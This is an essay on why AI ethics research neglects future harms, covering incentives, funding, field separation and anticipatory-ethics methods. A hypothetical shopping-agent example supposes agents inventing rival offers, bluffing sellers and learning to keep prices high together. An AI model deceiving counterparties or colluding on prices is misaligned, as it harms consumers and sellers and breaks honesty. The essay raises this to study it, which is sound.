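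Part of the problem was that nobody had taught the researchers how to anticipate the consequences of their work. None reported using existing brainstorming tools, such as cards with questions about a technology's effects. Students tended to assume that their supervisors would notice any danger, while several professors believed that courses had taught students to handle ethical problems. One new professor felt "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it". Others relied on their university's ethics board, although American rules specifically exclude effects on society at large from these boards' reviews.

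Some researchers thought their good intentions made harm unlikely. One professor, whose research was meant to reduce an existing problem, saw little point in worrying about its negative effects. Ethicists could easily reason the same way about a tool for reducing bias, though a company might use it to defend a hiring program it should have abandoned.

The interviewees also said that time spent imagining consequences delays the next paper, and that universities reward papers. One associate professor said that AI researchers could start a project and have a paper written within three months. Do and colleagues connect this with the "imperious immediacy of interest", the sociologist Robert Merton's 1936 term for wanting an immediate result so much that one ignores what else may follow.

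These were computer scientists, not specialists in AI ethics, but their training matters because machine-learning and language conferences publish a good deal of ethics research, and many authors there presumably had a similar education. Anticipating the effects of one's own software is a narrower task than studying future harms, but people who have never learned to do it will probably find the broader task difficult.

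The interviews are good evidence that researchers feel short of time and methods. They can't show that researchers with more of both would look further ahead, since some might use the extra time to write another paper. Anticipation isn't completely absent either, as one student recalled a supervisor rejecting an idea because of its possible harmful uses. Whether that happens seems to depend heavily on the supervisor.

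### What companies ask for

A company's needs affect which problems its AI ethics staff can study. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people working on AI ethics at eight technology companies between February and July 2023. The staff could often measure a problem but had little power to make a product team fix it. One applied scientist recalled being told, three months before a major launch, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

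Product teams typically set goals for two weeks to three months at a time, so a harm that might appear in two years falls outside their plans. A proposal to prevent it also competes badly with other proposals, because a colleague may be promising to improve the product's main measure of success by the end of the quarter, while the ethicist can't say how much damage a precaution would avert. If the precaution works, there may be no visible result, so the ethicist also struggles to justify next year's budget. This was a practical worry, since several participants were laid off before the study began or after their interviews.

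Three arguments did persuade product teams: that a law required the work, that it would improve the product, and that it would help to deal with a public crisis. The last two direct attention to current users and to damage that is already visible. The legal argument could also narrow the work, and some staff said that compliance had displaced projects to explain decisions and give users more control. One product manager said that if fairness would hurt the product and there was no legal risk in the near or medium term, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

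Better foresight would not always have helped. People working on generative AI at different companies told Ahlawat and colleagues that some faults that dominated the news after a release were already known inside the company, but fixing them hadn't been a priority.

This is strong evidence about what ethics staff experience, though product managers on the other side of these disputes might describe them differently. It is weaker evidence about universities. If corporate demand has shaped academic ethics, it hasn't done so very precisely, since participants at several companies thought much of the academic work on fairness didn't apply to their own work. For example, it often assumed that a company knew its users' demographic characteristics, which many companies don't.

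Laws can also create demand for work on future harms. The interviewees prepared for upcoming laws as well as existing ones, and one said that a single lawyer citing a regulation could override any amount of disagreement from executives. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, which gives them a legal reason to employ people who study harms that have never occurred. But a law about catastrophes gives them no similar reason to study slower changes, such as people ceasing to expect privacy.

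### Who pays for work on the future

A funder who wants proof of results will find it easier to support work on present harms. For comparison, Campos and Schiff point to environmental groups, which can measure wildlife diversity, water quality or carbon dioxide emissions. A funder of research on preventing an AI catastrophe has no such measure. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the funder still won't know whether the grant made a difference.

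Some philanthropists have nevertheless funded this work on a large scale. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. Open Philanthropy started a programme on AI risk the following year and had granted $330 million by 2023. Donors have funded online courses, fellowships, forums for sharing research without formal peer review, and organisations led by people without conventional academic careers. One training programme, SERI MATS, pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for six months.

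The result was a network in which people could learn about future risks, find work on them and reach an audience. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), calls it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper examines how the community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It gives the hypothetical example of a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, decides on a career in reducing AI risk and takes a job building language models. At each step, the community helps the student choose a path that an ordinary computer science department might never have suggested.

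People in AI safety got round many of the obstacles in training, evidence and publishing by building their own institutions, though this had some drawbacks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed and colleagues to argue that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and could become a monoculture. It proposes stricter rules on verification and on sharing research materials, so that outsiders can check claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly suggests that researchers who left academia's problems behind may also have lost some of its strengths. Ethicists who want to study the future could learn from AI safety's courses and fellowships without giving up peer review.

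Recent funding for AI safety is large but hard to total. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) warns that many of its figures are best guesses and that some money may appear twice. Its notes say that the grantmaker Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. For 2026, Macroscopic Ventures planned to donate $100 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20–40 million. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, obtained those commitments in 2025 from several funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Adding FAR.AI's income to its funders' spending would count the same money twice.

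There seems to be no comparable total for AI ethics. Its researchers work in philosophy, sociology, law, computer science and other departments, and much of their funding presumably comes through university salaries and general research grants not labelled "AI ethics". *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* gives a count of grants for reducing bias, but not their total value. Comparing only philanthropic funding would probably make AI ethics look poorer than it is. It is unclear which field has more money.

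The claim that funding favours present problems is therefore only partly right. A funder who insists on measurable results will tend to favour present problems, but a group of rich donors has deliberately favoured future ones. Those donors have mostly chosen technical work, and Campos and Schiff describe philanthropy in this area as unusually focused on technical rather than social issues. AI developers and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million. Its grants in Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* are mostly for tests for dangerous capabilities, but one is for a University of Toronto study of how sanctions might regulate groups of interacting language models, which is at least partly a question about institutions.

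### Two fields with few shared papers

If ethicists study present social harms and safety researchers study future technical ones, future social harms could go unstudied. This is more likely if the two groups seldom work together, and Roytburg and Miller provide the best evidence on how often they do.

Roytburg and Miller used a keyword search to reduce 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 to 11,831, then used a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking people who had written together. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. If authors had chosen collaborators without regard to field, about half of collaborations would have been.

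The 83.1% probably overstates the separation. Roytburg and Miller describe it as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively in one field. But that share would have been 100%, because a joint paper counts towards both authors' scores, so two people who had used entirely different keywords could never have written one together. The published percentages suggest that Roytburg and Miller divided everyone into two groups, presumably by placing authors with mixed vocabulary, who made up just over half of the network, in the nearer field. Writing together also makes two authors' scores more alike, which raises the percentage even if neither prefers partners from the same field.

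Their second network avoids this last problem because it links papers that share an author and labels each paper by its own words. In this network, 71.2% of links were within one field, again compared with roughly half by chance. The fields are separated, but less sharply than the headline figure suggests. A comparison with another pair of neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and robotics, would also be useful, because most researchers write with people who share their speciality.

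Roytburg and Miller also report in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers, and the best-connected 5% of authors appeared on 88.1% of them. When they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Almost all of the concentration therefore arises because a few prolific people in the network have written with a great many others, so it provides little evidence about relations between ethics and safety in particular.

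Authors are also closer together than Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" suggests. This table shows the share of author pairs connected by a chain of at most five collaborations.

| Pair of authors | Connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |
| One of each | 16.9% |

The last figure is lower than the 21.5% expected with shuffled labels. But it is higher than the figure for two ethicists, so ethics researchers were, on average, slightly easier to connect to safety researchers than to one another. AI ethics appears to be a loose collection of groups as well as a separate field. Co-authorship also doesn't show when people read and use each other's work without collaborating.

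Even moderate separation between AI ethics and AI safety could leave some subjects with nowhere to be published. Suppose somebody submits a paper on how AI agents might help landlords to coordinate rents. A reviewer at an ethics conference might ask which tenants this has harmed. A safety reviewer might ask for a benchmark, or ask what rents have to do with losing control of AI. The author could satisfy the first reviewer by studying rent-setting software already on the market, or the second by testing whether two language models collude in a simple game. Both would be worthwhile papers, but neither would examine what widespread use of agents might do to tenants.

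Roytburg and Miller describe a complaint that engineers find the recommendations of AI ethics hard to put into practice, because words such as "justice" and "inclusivity" don't specify what to change in a model. Future social harms may therefore seem too vague to engineers as well as too speculative to ethicists. Conferences can also reinforce the division between ethics and safety. Roytburg and Miller note that calls for papers still tend to put the two in different tracks, including at the conference founded to unite them.

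None of this shows that the separation between ethics and safety research has caused a gap. Two fields can divide a subject between them and still cover all of it, as heart surgeons and kidney specialists more or less do. The small number of papers on interacting AI systems is consistent with a gap, but those papers might be just as rare if ethicists and safety researchers worked together.

### Systems that change before results appear

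Publishing is slow even when researchers study only current systems. A randomised trial of whether language models help novices with biology laboratory work ran from June to August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. That is quick for a trial involving people, but by then the models it had tested already belonged to an earlier generation.

How much this matters depends on how fast AI improves. One measure is the length of task that AI agents can manage, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, it doubles three times during a year-long study, which makes it eight times as long. An agent that could manage one-hour tasks when the researchers recruited their first participant could manage a full working day's task by the time they finished. Slower progress would still leave a large difference:

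| Time since the system was tested | Growth if task length doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 11 times |

Longer tasks don't always mean greater harm, and some findings last much longer than others. An agent's measured error rate in booking medical appointments could be out of date within months, but a finding that patients can't get anyone to correct the errors might remain true for years, because it concerns the clinic more than the agent.

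Still, if a researcher waits until a harm is visible, spends a year studying it and then waits for publication, many people will have stopped using the systems the paper describes. To give advice about their replacements, the researcher has to predict whether the harm has persisted, grown or shrunk, even though the study was about a present harm.

Pressure to publish quickly can make researchers avoid the slowest and most informative studies. A test on an existing dataset might take three months, whereas a study of patients needs approval, recruitment and time for consequences to appear. Researchers may also struggle to update a published paper. Two of the people Do and colleagues interviewed had discovered unintended consequences after publication, but said they couldn't revise their papers without retracting them or adding substantial new research.

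Preprints shorten the wait for publication but not the year spent collecting data. Testing several generations of a model in the same study would help more, because readers could at least see whether the harm grew or shrank as the models improved.

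## Methods for examining harms that have not yet happened

Ethicists who want to look ahead have many methods available. De Jong cites a 2018 review that counted 35 ways of practising ethics in research and innovation, and says none has become dominant. Many of them belong to anticipatory ethics, the attempt to identify a technology's ethical problems early enough to change its design or use.

A method for examining future harms usually needs a description of the future and a standard for judging it. Some ethicists get the description from engineers, and others from forecasts, past controversies or the public. Most judge that future by today's morals, but a few think the technology will change those too.

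### Technology, artefact and application

Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, distinguishes two ways of handling uncertainty about how a technology will develop. One is to consider only the features that nearly every version will share. For example, people knew early on that nuclear power would produce radioactive waste, whatever the reactor design. The other is to forecast particular devices and uses, which identifies many more problems but is more likely to be wrong. Brey prefers forecasting, and divides the work into three levels to make it systematic.

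The *technology* level covers techniques, such as splitting atomic nuclei. The *artefact* level covers what people make with them, including reactors, bombs and smoke detectors. The *application* level covers a particular use in its setting, such as running a power station beside a town whose residents object to the noise. The most general problems aren't always the most important. Brey thinks that any problem with nuclear technology as such probably matters less than the specific problems of nuclear weapons and nuclear energy.

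Once the ethicist has a forecast, the next stage is to identify problems by turning each value into conditions that a device could meet or fail. Privacy, for example, becomes the ability to control who sees information about oneself, and the ethicist checks whether users of each forecast device would have that control. Brey gives a checklist of values under four headings: harms and risks, rights, distributive justice, and well-being and the common good. No list is complete (his omits rights for robots), so he also recommends surveying the literature and asking what stakeholders value.

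The ethicist then assesses how important each problem is, how likely it is to become significant in society, and which values conflict. Designers can use the results to change the product, and governments can use them to write rules.

Forecasting is the weakest part of these methods. Brey thinks engineers alone can usually explain a technology and where it is going. For artefacts and applications, he recommends using existing forecasts and holding discussions with a wider group that includes historians, sociologists and marketing experts. But in AI, even the technology has surprised many people. Lazar recalls that in mid-2022 many thought real competence with language or the visual arts would require artificial general intelligence. When he wrote, less than three years later, models could produce almost any content a talented person could.

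### A shopping agent at three levels

Suppose a company is developing an AI agent that shops and negotiates for its user. The user asks for a fridge under £400, and the agent searches, haggles with sellers and pays.

At the technology level, engineers would explain that AI agents that make purchases interpret loose instructions and take many steps without supervision. Almost any version will therefore sometimes buy something its user didn't want, and somebody will have to pay for the mistake. These agents will also need a lot of personal information.

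At the artefact level, the ethicist would look at this company's product, an agent that stores the highest price its user will accept. If sellers can find out that this is £400, they will all ask for £400. If the company earns commission from sellers, it might also design the agent to favour those that pay the most.

At the application level, the ethicist would vary the users and the settings. A man with dementia, for example, might order the same fridge twice. A tenant whose agent bargains too hard over the rent could lose a home rather than a discount. A shopkeeper might have to deal with thousands of haggling programs a day.

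Customers without agents could also pay for everyone else's discounts. Suppose a shop sells 100 kettles at £30 each. If half its customers have agents that bargain the price down to £25, the shop has to charge the other half £35 to take the same £3,000. If 80 customers have agents, the remaining 20 would have to pay £50. Most people would go elsewhere long before the price got that high, but some couldn't, such as people in a village with only one shop.

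An ethicist would find this last problem only by varying the share of customers who have agents. Someone who examined one user and one purchase at a time would conclude that the agent saves people money. Brey's method allows either analysis and gives no guidance on which parts of the setting to vary. Still, even a fairly quick analysis would produce useful advice for the designers: the agent should hide the user's maximum price from sellers, disclose any commission, and ask for confirmation before large purchases.

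One objection is that ethicists who use a checklist import their own values. Brey tries to include only widely accepted values, but acknowledges that lists could instead reflect European, Asian, conservative or Christian values. Floridi and Strait (2020) compare the main methods in *Ethical Foresight Analysis*. They say that a method can't determine which ethical theory to apply, and recommend using several.

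Using several ethical theories helps to identify problems, because a utilitarian and a defender of individual rights will notice different things. It helps less when the problems conflict. For example, an AI agent that knows more about its user can probably negotiate a lower price for a fridge, so somebody has to decide how much privacy to give up for the saving. Studies of present harms involve similar choices, since an auditor has to choose a measure of fairness before testing a hiring program. The best available remedy is for ethicists to publish their list of problems and how they ranked them, so that people with other values can redo the evaluation.

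### Scenarios in which morals change

Brey's method mostly judges future devices by current values. Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding wanted to avoid this, and in 2010 published a method now usually called techno-moral scenarios. They thought technology can change how people interpret a value and how much they care about it. For example, if software advises on most medical decisions, people may change what they mean by holding a doctor responsible.

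A project page from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, lists three faults in ordinary scenarios that a method for examining future harms should correct. Ordinary scenarios usually rely on technologists, who tend to treat moral questions haphazardly. The scenarios also depict societies without disputes and assume that technology will not change people's moral beliefs.

The method has three steps:

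1. Describe the technology and the current moral beliefs, practices and rules that bear on it, perhaps with some history of how they developed.
2. Work out the likely controversies. The ethicist lists what supporters promise, then the objections that people have typically raised to earlier technologies, then the replies to those objections.
3. Judge how people would most plausibly settle the controversies, and write the story of how they got there.

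The second step relies on patterns that tend to recur in arguments about new technologies. *Exploring techno-moral change* (2009) calls these patterns the "grammar" of such discussions. Critics commonly say that an invention won't work, that it violates somebody's rights, that only the rich will benefit, or that it will make life worse in ways nobody can measure. An ethicist who knows the patterns can draft much of a debate before it happens.

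Boenink and her colleagues divided moral change into local changes in how people handle particular cases, changes in the norms of institutions, and very slow changes in abstract principles. Floridi and Strait use self-driving cars to show how change at one level might lead to change at another. The cars alter city planning, which alters what people think of driving a petrol car. Insurers and legislators respond, and eventually society changes its idea of who is negligent when somebody dies on the road. They say that the more successful methods forecast local changes more reliably than larger changes, because there are fewer unknowns. This is plausible, but they give no figures.

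### The shopping agent ten years later

To apply the method to the shopping agent, an ethicist would begin with today's morals of buying and selling. People generally tolerate some bluffing in a negotiation but object to lies about facts. In many countries they expect a shop to charge everyone the same price. They also expect a person who bargains for a client to be loyal to them.

The controversy might start with a promise that agents will save everyone time and money, and will especially help people who hate haggling. Critics reply that sellers will get agents too, so the savings will disappear. Then a newspaper reports that agents have been inventing rival offers to get discounts. The company says that human buyers often do the same, and critics reply that agents do it on a much larger scale.

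In one plausible resolution, sellers' agents start to bluff too, and people gradually stop thinking of false statements between machines as lies. Ten years later, paying the advertised price seems careless, as forgetting to claim a refund does now. A pensioner who pays £50 for a kettle gets little sympathy because she could have used an agent. In another, people become so tired of negotiated prices that they demand a legal right to a fixed price.

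Brey's method would probably have missed that the pensioner loses other people's sympathy. His ethicist could find that she pays more, and would call it unfair by current standards. The scenario shows how those standards might change until hardly anyone complains, a difficulty that also arises with privacy. It also suggests an early step, such as protecting fixed prices while people still expect them.

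But the scenario could easily leave out the hidden commission, because a public that never hears of it won't argue about it. Brey makes a similar criticism. The method predicts what people will argue about, and some serious problems never become controversies because the technology is too complicated or opaque. People may also argue for years about a supposed danger that rests on a misunderstanding. He also objects that an ethicist should say how a dispute ought to end, as well as how it probably will. The price of the pensioner's £50 kettle wouldn't become fair just because people came to accept it.

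Floridi and Strait add that reliance on past debates makes it hard to notice unprecedented problems. For example, two agents might learn to keep prices high without being told to. The history of price-fixing might help researchers notice this, but the history of haggling would be of little help.

Another common objection is that nobody can falsify a scenario. This is fair for a whole story, because if the fixed-price law never arrives, the ethicist can say that the story was only about what might happen. But the ethicist can make parts of it testable by writing down early signs in advance. For example, if bluffing agents are going to change people's idea of lying, complaints about them should appear within a few years of their release. If almost nobody complains, the ethicist should revise the story. The original paper's example, about medical experiments on people, covered Dutch society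 from 2010 to 2030. More than three-quarters of that period is over, so somebody could compare the example with what has happened so far.

### What a scenario leaves uncertain

Someone who wants to improve a scenario needs to know more than that the future is uncertain. In *Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Diakopoulos and Hullman (2020) borrow three more precise categories of uncertainty from statistics. They treat a scenario as a small model of society, in which the researcher chooses what to include and then estimates how each part behaves. Their example is an earlier study of deepfakes (synthetic audio or video of real people) in elections, which built scenarios from elements such as who makes the fake, why, and how and when it spreads during the campaign.

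*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that somebody could obtain. For example, a researcher who assumes that true stories spread faster online than false ones will write misleading scenarios, because research has found the opposite. The researcher could correct this mistake by reading that research, and could learn about harassment from former candidates who faced it.

*Ontological* uncertainty concerns whether the model contains the right things. Someone who leaves social media out of the model can't imagine a deepfake spreading there, however well they estimate everything else. People may also disagree about what counts as a harm, since they define fairness in different ways. Colleagues from other fields can suggest what is missing, but they can't show that the model is complete.

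*Aleatory* uncertainty is chance. One deepfake goes viral and a similar one doesn't, and no amount of preparation would have told the researcher which.

These categories suggest how to spend limited time studying the shopping agent. Whether people will trust it with their bank details is mainly an epistemic question, and a small trial could answer much of it. The neglect of customers in the kettle example is an ontological problem, which interviews with shopkeepers might reveal. The timing of a scandal is largely a matter of chance, so the ethicist should write one scenario in which it breaks in the agent's first month and another in which it breaks in the fifth year.

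The boundaries between the categories aren't always clear, because something that looks like chance may turn out to have a cause. Nanayakkara and colleagues offer the categories as an analogy and don't test whether researchers who use them write better scenarios. Most practically, they ask researchers to explain how they chose and estimated the parts of a scenario. They suspect that people tend to expect good results from something they have just invented, and readers can correct for this only if they can see the assumptions.

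### Six families of method

Floridi and Strait based their comparison on a literature review from early 2018. It covers six families, including Brey's method and techno-moral scenarios.

| Family | What goes in | What comes out | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panels and prediction markets | Experts' anonymous answers, or many people's bets | A short list of likely outcomes, or a single probability | Participants may not understand the technology |
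| Technology assessment | Expert studies, surveys and focus groups | Advice to decision-makers, or changes to a design | Slow and expensive |
| Ethical technology assessment | Repeated talks with developers, guided by nine topics | Areas of disagreement, and options for the next version | Few outside voices |
| Techno-moral scenarios | Past controversies, literature and workshops | A story of how technology and morals might change | Describes what may happen without judging it |
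| ETICA, a method used in European policy | Government, academic and other texts | Ranked problems and policy recommendations | Unchecked sources and often vague advice |
| Brey's three levels | Experts, existing forecasts and a checklist | Problems in several plausible futures | Takes time, and the checklist depends on the ethicist's values |

In a Delphi panel, a facilitator questions experts separately, looks for points of agreement in their anonymous answers, and sends out new questions until only the most likely outcomes remain. Anonymity is supposed to stop a famous professor from swaying the rest. But this narrowing can discard the answer of the one expert who has noticed something unusual, a serious drawback when the purpose is to find harms nobody has seen before. Prediction markets are even narrower, because bettors need a verifiable outcome. They could bet on whether a regulator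 will fine the maker of a shopping agent by 2030, but could hardly bet on whether haggling will have become less honest. In 2020 Floridi and Strait found no record of anyone using such a market to forecast a technology's ethical effects.

They judge the methods partly by whether companies would use them, and conclude that firms in a hurry will avoid anything that takes months or reveals their plans. This is realistic, but it shouldn't count against a method that a government or university could use. A Facebook academic grant helped to pay for their research. They also point out that most methods leave out who is making the product. Facebook's dating service raised questions that a small dating company's wouldn't, because Facebook already held so much other information about its users. A shopping agent from a company that also runs a large online shop needs a different analysis from one made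 by a consumer group.

Many of these methods can leave out the public. The developers in an ethical technology assessment and the experts on a Delphi panel may have little in common with the people a product will affect. Some forms of technology assessment therefore involve citizens from the start. In one recent version, Designing by Debate, organisers list the groups that earlier projects overlooked, bring them together for intensive sessions, and check the proposed solutions with them. *How to anticipate the mediation of values with stakeholders* (Geenen, Matos Castano and van der Voort, 2020) proposes a design-based way to produce techno-moral scenarios with stakeholders.

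Floridi and Strait worry that participants who don't understand a technology can't foresee its effects. Whether they can depends on the question. A village shopkeeper can't estimate how capable AI agents will be in five years, but if someone tells her that half her customers will use them to haggle over every purchase, she can probably predict the consequences better than an engineer can. It therefore makes sense to ask engineers about capabilities and affected people about consequences, although some affected people, such as those not yet born, can't take part.

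### Matching the method to the technology's maturity

De Jong thinks part of the long argument over speculation comes from using the right methods at the wrong time. She sorts the methods into two approaches. *Outcomes-oriented* ethics examines a technology's possible consequences, and includes Brey's method and techno-moral scenarios. *Meaning-oriented* ethics examines the promises people make about a technology now, who makes them, and what they assume. Nordmann's vision assessment is one example.

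She then links the two approaches to Technology Readiness Levels, a nine-point scale that NASA developed to describe how close an invention is to use. Her term "ethics readiness" refers to how well a technology can support detailed ethical scrutiny, not whether it is morally acceptable.

| Readiness level | State of the technology | Suitable ethics |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Basic research, up to a proof of concept | Mainly the study of promises, assumptions and concepts |
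| 4–6 | Tests and prototypes | Both approaches, with more attention to particular devices and uses |
| 7–9 | Demonstrations in real conditions, then sale | Mainly the study of consequences, in increasing detail |

If the shopping agent were still a sketch, the ethicist would ask who decided that people want to be free of shopping, and who would profit if they were. The questions about commission and secret price limits would become worth answering once a prototype existed.

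De Jong uses quantum technology as her test case. She puts quantum computing at levels 1–3 and quantum sensing, which makes very precise measurements, between 4 and 9. The scale suggests that ethicists should be studying the consequences of sensing in detail, but most of the debate is about computing, which is more dramatic and less developed.

She allows exceptions when the consequences could be catastrophic. Organisations are already preparing new encryption in case large quantum computers break the old kind, and she thinks the possible damage may justify this, provided it is realistic to expect such computers to work. She describes the scale as a rule of thumb and asks anyone who departs from it to explain why.

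Using a technology's readiness level to decide when to study companies' promises and when to study consequences is a sensible rule of thumb, but it suits AI less well than quantum sensing. A single AI agent may be at level 9 for reordering dog food and level 4 for negotiating a mortgage, and the company might close that gap with a software update. The scale also measures how well a product works, while ethicists are often uncertain about what happens when millions of people use it. A perfectly reliable shopping agent would reach the highest level before anyone knew how it would affect prices. Ethicists who study AI agents should therefore probably start on consequences earlier than the scale suggests, and keep studying companies' promises after the product is on sale.

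### Hazards and opportunities within the horizon

Lazar's approach is mostly a set of limits on what ethicists should try to foresee, rather than a procedure. He believes AI meets all four of his conditions for early ethical work.

Language models have progressed rapidly. Earlier models spent the same amount of computation on every word and could not easily abandon a bad line of reasoning. Newer "reasoning" models can work longer on difficult problems and backtrack from dead ends. Lazar concluded that nobody could confidently say where progress would stop, though he didn't expect unlimited gains.

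The second condition is that discoveries could reach the public quickly. Besides Facebook's quick use of new research, he points to Microsoft and Amazon, which have added new models to existing products, and to start-ups that have built products around abilities models don't have yet. When a good enough model appears, the start-ups can put it straight into software customers already use.

The third is a wide range between the best and worst outcomes. He thinks even fairly ordinary AI might speed up economic growth tenfold, transform work, or give cyberattackers a lasting advantage over defenders.

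The last is that people have some influence over the result. An ethicist can advise doctors on whether to use a drug but can't redesign its side effects, whereas the developers of an AI agent can choose its safeguards. But an ethicist has to persuade the developers first, which the company staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed often couldn't do.

To limit speculation, Lazar tells ethicists to stay within the technological horizon, the range of futures they can reasonably understand from current AI and current institutions. If ethicists let laws, markets and politics vary freely as well as technology, they have to forecast an entire society. If they imagine an AI unrelated to existing systems, almost anything could happen, and they could not influence it except by stopping AI research.

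Within the horizon, they look for particular features of a system that would make good or bad results more likely. They don't try to predict the overall outcome. Lazar considers three possible futures for AI agents:

- They might remain impressive in demonstrations but too unreliable for everyday use.
- They might do nearly everything a competent person can do on a computer.
- They might far surpass people.

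An ethicist can study each possible future without deciding which is most likely. In the first, the main hazard of a shopping agent is that it occasionally buys the wrong thing, so users need an easy way to undo mistakes. In the second, a hazard is that a large online shop might supply the agent and use it to steer users towards its own products. That future also offers an opportunity, because an independent agent could compare every shop and read the terms and conditions that almost nobody reads. In the third, a small shop negotiating with such an agent might need the kind of legal protection that consumers have now.

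This approach considers opportunities as well as harms. Lazar says reviewers accept speculation about what might go wrong more readily than speculation about what would be useful to build. He wants ethicists to help decide both what agents are for and how to restrain them.

Lazar's approach avoids overconfident forecasts, but its separate findings can be hard to use. A government deciding whether to license shopping agents needs some view of their overall effect, which a list of nine hazards and four opportunities doesn't provide. Effects can also interact. In the kettle example, each agent gets its own user a discount, and the ethicist sees the harm only after adding the purchases together. Lazar partly acknowledges this problem by saying that anticipatory ethics needs social science alongside it, which for the shopping agent would mean an economist's model of prices.

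### Transformative AI and the speed of change

It is harder to say whether transformative AI lies within the horizon. Lazar defines it as AI that would rapidly and radically change almost every sector of society, with unprecedented abilities that are hard to anticipate in detail. If its abilities are that hard to anticipate, it seems to lie beyond the horizon by definition. He can answer that a reasonable understanding doesn't require every detail, but that makes the horizon a matter of judgement, and he accepts that experts disagree about where it lies.

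Lazar suggests three ways to study such AI, in order of increasing ambition.

The most cautious method is to take a future that a company says it wants and look for problems in it. Suppose a company promises a superintelligence that is safe and does what its makers intend. Lazar would ask how the public could keep meaningful control over it. People who left all their difficult decisions to such a system might lose the ability to govern themselves, even if its decisions were good. If the company has no answer, that is already a reason to criticise its plan.

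A bolder approach is to identify which existing theories and institutions would stop working in a society changed by AI. Many political theories assume that people are roughly equal in ability and that they are vulnerable to and dependent on one another. An AI agent that counted as a moral person might be able to copy itself, merge with another agent, or split in two. A rule of one vote each would be hard to apply to an agent that could quickly become a thousand voters. The aim is to give philosophers a list of theories and institutions to revise, without predicting what the new society will be like.

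The most ambitious approach is to construct a moral or political theory for a world with transformative AI. Lazar thinks this is riskier, but more defensible if the theory explains how society would reach that world as well as describing it. It would be a mistake to hold everything except AI constant, as is sensible for shopping agents, because transformative AI is expected to change the rest of society too.

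He gives three main reasons for thinking that transformative AI is close enough to study. First, he sees a significant chance that it will arrive within a decade, and if it does, its design will probably resemble that of today's systems at least as much as DeepSeek's R1 (2025) resembles GPT-2 (2019). Second, society's broad structure is stable enough for ethicists to know what sort of world it will enter. Third, today's leading companies will probably build it, so people can influence its developers now. He therefore wants philosophers to prepare something like standard operating procedures, which others could adapt at short notice.

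Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, affects these reasons differently. It is compatible with the claim about design, but that claim has another weakness, which is that a similar design is only modest evidence about abilities and weaker evidence about social effects. Someone who knew GPT-2 thoroughly in 2019 could have predicted that its successors would write better prose, but would have found it much harder to predict that they would work through difficult problems and correct their own mistakes, let alone what society would do with them.

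The claim about stability depends heavily on how quickly change comes, because current institutions are a better guide to the next eight years than to the next forty. Factories, for example, had electricity for decades before most of them reorganised their work around it, and labour law changed a good deal in the meantime. But slow change would also reduce the need to look so far ahead, because ethicists could study the next few years, watch what happened, and then study the few years after that.

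How quickly AI changes society also affects who has influence over its effects. If the change takes only a few years from AI's invention, the developers' choices are likely to be decisive. If AI spreads slowly, more of the important decisions will belong to the hospitals, employers and governments that adopt it, and ethicists who focus only on AI companies will not reach many of the people making them.

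Lazar ends by arguing that studying transformative AI now is both feasible and urgent if it will resemble today's systems and arrive in a world much like today's, and neither otherwise. But feasibility and urgency don't always go together. Preparing for an unfamiliar kind of AI that spread within a year would be urgent and very difficult. If a familiar kind took forty years to spread, it would be easier to study, at least in its early stages, but the work would be less urgent.

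The most ambitious of his three ways to study transformative AI depends most on who is right about how fast AI will develop, because it needs an account of how society will change and roughly when. The list of failing theories depends less on the timing. If software agents ever count as moral persons, the rule of one vote per person will be a problem whether that takes ten years or fifty. Criticism of a company's plans depends least on the timing, since the company is already raising money and hiring people to carry them out.

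## How earlier predictions of harm from AI turned out

People have predicted social harms from digital technology for at least 25 years, and some of the predictions are now old enough to check. Checking them is more useful than arguing further about whether such forecasts are possible in principle. But anyone can judge a prediction generously or harshly to suit an existing opinion, so it helps to choose the criteria before looking at the cases.

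### Four tests

1. Was the prediction specific enough for people to agree beforehand on what would count as its coming true?
2. Did it appear before anyone had documented the harm?
3. Did the harm occur, and was it roughly as bad as predicted?
4. Did the warning change what anybody did?

The prediction that "AI will affect employment" fails the first test because almost any outcome would fit it. The second test excludes audits that find bias in products already on sale. These audits can do a great deal of good, but they identify existing harm rather than predict it. The third test is about harm to people. A researcher who gets a chatbot to write a convincing fake news story has shown that deception is possible, but not that anyone was deceived.

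The third and fourth tests can conflict. If a company fixes its product because of a warning, the harm doesn't occur and the prediction looks wrong. Adding up a prediction's marks would therefore be a mistake.

### Filter bubbles, targeted advertising and the 2024 elections

In 2001 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned that the internet would let people shut out opinions they disliked. Ten years later the activist Eli Pariser argued that software was doing this for them, and called the result a "filter bubble". In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar sees the early predictions as examples of technological determinism and says things turned out to be much more complicated.

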